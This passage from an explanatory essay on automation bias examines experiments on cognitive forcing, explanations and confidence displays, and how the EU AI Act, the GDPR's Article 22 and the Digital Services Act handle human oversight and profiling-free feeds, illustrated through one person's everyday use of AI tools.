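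Forcing may also give the least help to the people most inclined to accept advice. Buçinca and colleagues asked participants how much they enjoy mental effort. When the AI was wrong, those who enjoy it got both choices right 11 per cent of the time with forcing and 2 per cent without. For the others, the figures were 6 and 3 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbot designs, cites a later experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing measures failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy mental effort.

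### Explanations and displayed confidence

Explanations meant to help people notice when software's reasoning is flawed often just make its advice more convincing. Romeo and Conti found that both very technical and very simple explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among less experienced people who know little about AI.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) trace these failures to the effort of checking. In their maze experiments, explanations did not change how often people followed wrong advice on easy mazes. They did reduce this error on harder mazes, where checking the explanation took much less effort than solving the maze. Earlier studies had often used explanations that took as much work to check as doing the task. For instance, a person checking an AI's estimate of the calories in each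 part of a meal has to estimate them all again.

If that is right, an explanation is useful when it directs people to something they can easily check. A driver who is told "The tunnel is closed until noon" can easily check this if she can see the sign from where she is. A chatbot's paragraph about the colour of a football kit is harder to check unless the reader has the film to hand. People may skip even an easy check. They opened the sources in Google's written answers in only 1 per cent of visits.

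Software can also display its confidence. One of Buçinca and colleagues' comparison designs showed the AI's confidence whenever it was low, but people did no better than with an explanation alone. This is disappointing, because a confidence display can show people what to check.

A good display could save Ruth time on her answer keys. Suppose that 3 keys in 100 are wrong, a check takes a minute, and each error she misses wastes an hour. If she checks all 100, she spends 100 minutes to save 180, a net gain of 80 minutes. Now suppose the system marks 10 keys as doubtful, and 2 of the 3 errors are among them. If she checks only those, she spends 10 minutes to save 120, a net gain of 110 minutes. Checking the other 90 would take 90 minutes and save only 60.

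This works only if the marked keys are more likely than the others to contain errors. If the system picked the 10 keys at random, they would contain 0.3 errors on average, and Ruth would gain just 8 minutes. She would also probably treat an unmarked key as safe.

### Where the effort falls

Designers can make advice harder to accept or harder to reject, and everyday software usually makes it harder to reject. Ruth can send the suggested reply "Sounds good!" with one tap, but she has to type any other reply herself.

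*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), cited in the International AI Safety Report 2026, describes an experiment with 2,784 people that tested the effect of requiring them to correct errors as well as flag them. Participants read tables from company reports and judged whether a greenhouse gas figure, supposedly found by an AI, was correct. The researchers had written the suggestions and planted errors in some. Half the participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while the other half also had to enter the right one.

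The extra effort of having to enter the right figure made people accept more suggestions, both correct and incorrect. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 per cent compared with 66, but the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for factors such as age and time spent.

The balance would be different with more reliable software. Four of the seven suggestions that counted towards the results were wrong, whereas a spam filter or a navigation app errs far less often. When more of the advice is correct, people have more good advice to reject by mistake, so a design that makes rejection harder could improve their accuracy. That design would still be a bad one where a single missed error does great harm.

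Beck and colleagues suggest having one group of people flag errors and another correct them. Someone using a navigation app alone can't divide the work this way, but the app could let her report a bad route without having to propose a better one.

Making people try harder has its limits too. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no effect, though money combined with feedback helped Shaw and Nave's puzzle solvers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) suggests that much of the automation bias in experiments comes from participants with no reason to care. Of the 13 studies it compares, the four without automation bias all tested experts on tasks from their own field, but expertise could explain this just as well as motivation could. A pause or a bonus can't help someone who wouldn't recognise the mistake. Beck and colleagues'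 participants caught 82 per cent of the misspelled numbers but only 31 per cent of the errors that required them to understand the reporting rules.

The companies that design these measures may also not want them to work too well. Chapman and Steinberg (2026), in *Measuring Risk*, examined internal documents released in American lawsuits against TikTok and Meta. According to the documents, TikTok's leadership accepted screen-time tools only if they reduced use by no more than 5 per cent, which is at most 12 minutes a day for a teenager who spends four hours on the app. Most of the documents come from the plaintiffs, and the companies say they have not had a full chance to present other evidence.

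### Human oversight in the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, mentions automation bias by name. Article 14 requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee their use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The system must also enable them to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on it too much.

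Awareness is probably the weakest of these safeguards. The students in the flight simulator knew that their aid made mistakes, and warning people that a writing assistant was biased did not stop it from shifting their opinions. Giving an overseer the power to reverse an output helps more, but only if the overseer can tell when to use it. Romeo and Conti, citing Ruschemeier and Hondrich (2024), say that existing rules, including the AI Act, don't adequately address automation bias.

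The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus amendments, in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed areas such as hiring, education and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts.

Even then, Article 14 will apply to almost nothing in Ruth's morning. The list of high-risk uses doesn't include spam filters, route planning or suggested replies. In 2023 the European Parliament wanted to add the recommendation systems of the largest social media platforms, but the final law leaves them out. The list covers software that scores people's creditworthiness but explicitly exempts software that detects financial fraud, so the bank's filter isn't covered either. Software that writes Ruth's answer keys probably wouldn't count as high-risk, though software that graded her pupils probably would.

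### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions when a contract requires the decision, the law authorises it, or the person has explicitly agreed to it. Where the exception is a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

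The word "solely" seemed to let companies avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the software recommended. The Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed that loophole in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A woman who couldn't get a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms and argued that the lenders made the decisions. The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases when the score is too low.

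The judgment considers who actually makes the decision rather than who signs the letter, an approach to delegation that largely suits this subject. But a high rate of agreement with the score is an imperfect test, since a loan officer who nearly always follows the score may still be checking every file. A court would also need to know what she does when the score is wrong. The judgment doesn't specify how much influence the score must have to meet its "strongly" standard.

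### A feed without profiling

The Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, applies to a feed as a whole. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main factors behind their recommendations and, if they offer several ways of ranking, to let people switch easily at any time. Under Article 38, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer at least one way of ranking that doesn't use profiling (using personal data to predict things such as a person's interests).

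Profiling can remain the default. *Mysterious and Manipulative Black Boxes* (2023) notes that an opt-out was citizens' most common proposal in the public consultation, and that lawmakers did not adopt a stronger version, in which profiling would be off unless people opted in. Since most people leave defaults alone, the choice of default probably matters more than anything in the explanation that Article 27 requires.

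Meta's apps show how a platform can offer a feed without profiling that few people will keep using. According to Bits of Freedom (2025), a Dutch digital rights group, Facebook and Instagram hid this feed behind a logo, and people who chose it lost direct access to features such as messages. The apps also switched back to the profiled feed whenever someone closed them or moved to another section.

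Bits of Freedom sued, and on 2 October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make the option easy to find and to remember each person's choice. According to Fabbri's *Ineffective by design* (2026), the court saw having to choose repeatedly as a cause of "choice fatigue" and an infringement of users' autonomy. Meta said the changes would take at least six to twelve months, but introduced them for most Dutch users on 6 January 2026. Meta lost its appeal in March and has since taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court. The order covers only the Netherlands.

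EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, has made a similar complaint about YouTube, saying that the platform's option without profiling is hard to reach. Auditors can also struggle to establish that such an option does anything. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) quotes TikTok's auditors, who could not get enough evidence to determine whether changing the settings had properly altered the recommendations throughout the period they examined.

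No public figures show how many people choose a feed without profiling. In August 2025 the European Commission advertised for outside experts to help it study questions including how often people switch. Reported use of other optional settings is low. Chapman and Steinberg report that fewer than 2 per cent of minors used many of the platforms' safety tools, and that Meta correctly predicted that 99 per cent of teenagers would not turn on reminders to take a break. By March 2025, about 2.6 million people in the EU had filtered words or hashtags on TikTok, fewer than 3 in 100 of its users there. By contrast, about a quarter of the participants in the X experiment were already using the chronological feed, which X offered in a tab next to the default.

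These numbers come from different people and tools, but they suggest that ease of access matters. The Dutch ruling could provide a better test. Meta kept about 4 per cent of users on the old design until at least mid-March, saying it needed to fix technical problems. If it picked them at random, it could compare how many people in each group chose the feed without profiling, and so distinguish those who didn't want that feed from those who couldn't find it or keep it.

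Take-up might also be low because the alternative is poor. The DSA Observatory's *The Regulation of Recommender Systems Under the DSA* (2024) questions how useful an unpersonalised feed is. Ruth may want to see her friends' posts first and none from angry strangers, but neither the profiled feed nor a feed of the latest posts will give her that. Article 38 lets her refuse profiling but gives her no say in what the platform prioritises when it ranks posts.

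### Decisions too small to count

Article 22 applies to one decision at a time, and each decision about Ruth's feed is small. Moving one post down doesn't affect her as significantly as refusing her a loan would. But the same software makes such decisions every time she opens the app, and she spends about 300 hours a year on the feed. Article 22 provides no obvious way to consider the combined effect of these decisions.

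| Delegation | Why the rules mostly miss it |
|---|---|
| Suggested replies and autocomplete | Not high-risk, and no single suggestion has a significant effect |
| Spam filter and sorted notifications | Not high-risk, and one hidden message rarely matters enough |
| Refused card payment | Fraud detection is exempt from the high-risk list, and a refused coffee is a small loss |
| Route to work | Not high-risk, and the fastest route need not depend on a profile |
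| Headphones bought by an agent | Not high-risk, and a poor choice costs a few pounds |

Some cases are exceptions. A job offer lost in a spam folder could change someone's life, and Article 22 might well apply to a bank that froze an account because of a fraud score. Google Maps is on the EU's list of very large platforms, so Article 38 covers its recommendations. But an option without profiling wouldn't help the driver who never sees the coast road, because the app can leave that road out without knowing anything about her.

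The DSA comes closest to dealing with many small decisions at once, because it also requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their designs. In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found TikTok's design in breach, naming infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalised recommendations together (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). Fabbri describes similar preliminary findings against Meta in July. The Commission has to show only that the company failed to deal with the design's effects over time, not that any one video harmed anyone. Nothing comparable applies to a phone's notification settings or a small company's app.

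### How often to interrupt people

Applying the strictest measures to every small decision would be worse than leaving the gaps. At 200 decisions a day, Buçinca and colleagues' 30-second wait would take up an hour and 40 minutes of Ruth's day. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, warns that too much disruption can also increase mental load and make people perform worse.

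When approval prompts appear too often, people may stop reading them. Suppose Ruth must approve each of the 50 steps an AI agent takes, only one of which spends money. If she gets bored and reads one prompt in ten, she has a 10 per cent chance of reading the one that matters. If prompts appeared only before the agent spent money, sent a message or deleted something, she might see only two, and would be far more likely to read both. Experienced users of coding agents already tend to waive step-by-step approval, so a rule that required it everywhere might mostly lead people to click approve without reading.

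Friction is therefore most useful when an action is hard to undo, when there is good reason to doubt the software's decision, or when the person can easily catch a mistake. For other decisions, it is better for Ruth to choose once for each kind of delegation, with no option preselected, and for the software to remember her choice, as the Amsterdam court ordered Meta to do.

A saved choice can go out of date when the software changes, and X has changed its ranking. X could ask Ruth again, but asking after every adjustment would bring back the fatigue, so someone has to decide which changes are big enough to mention. A company that expects people to refuse has a reason to call a change small, so regulators or outside auditors would need to see the changes too.
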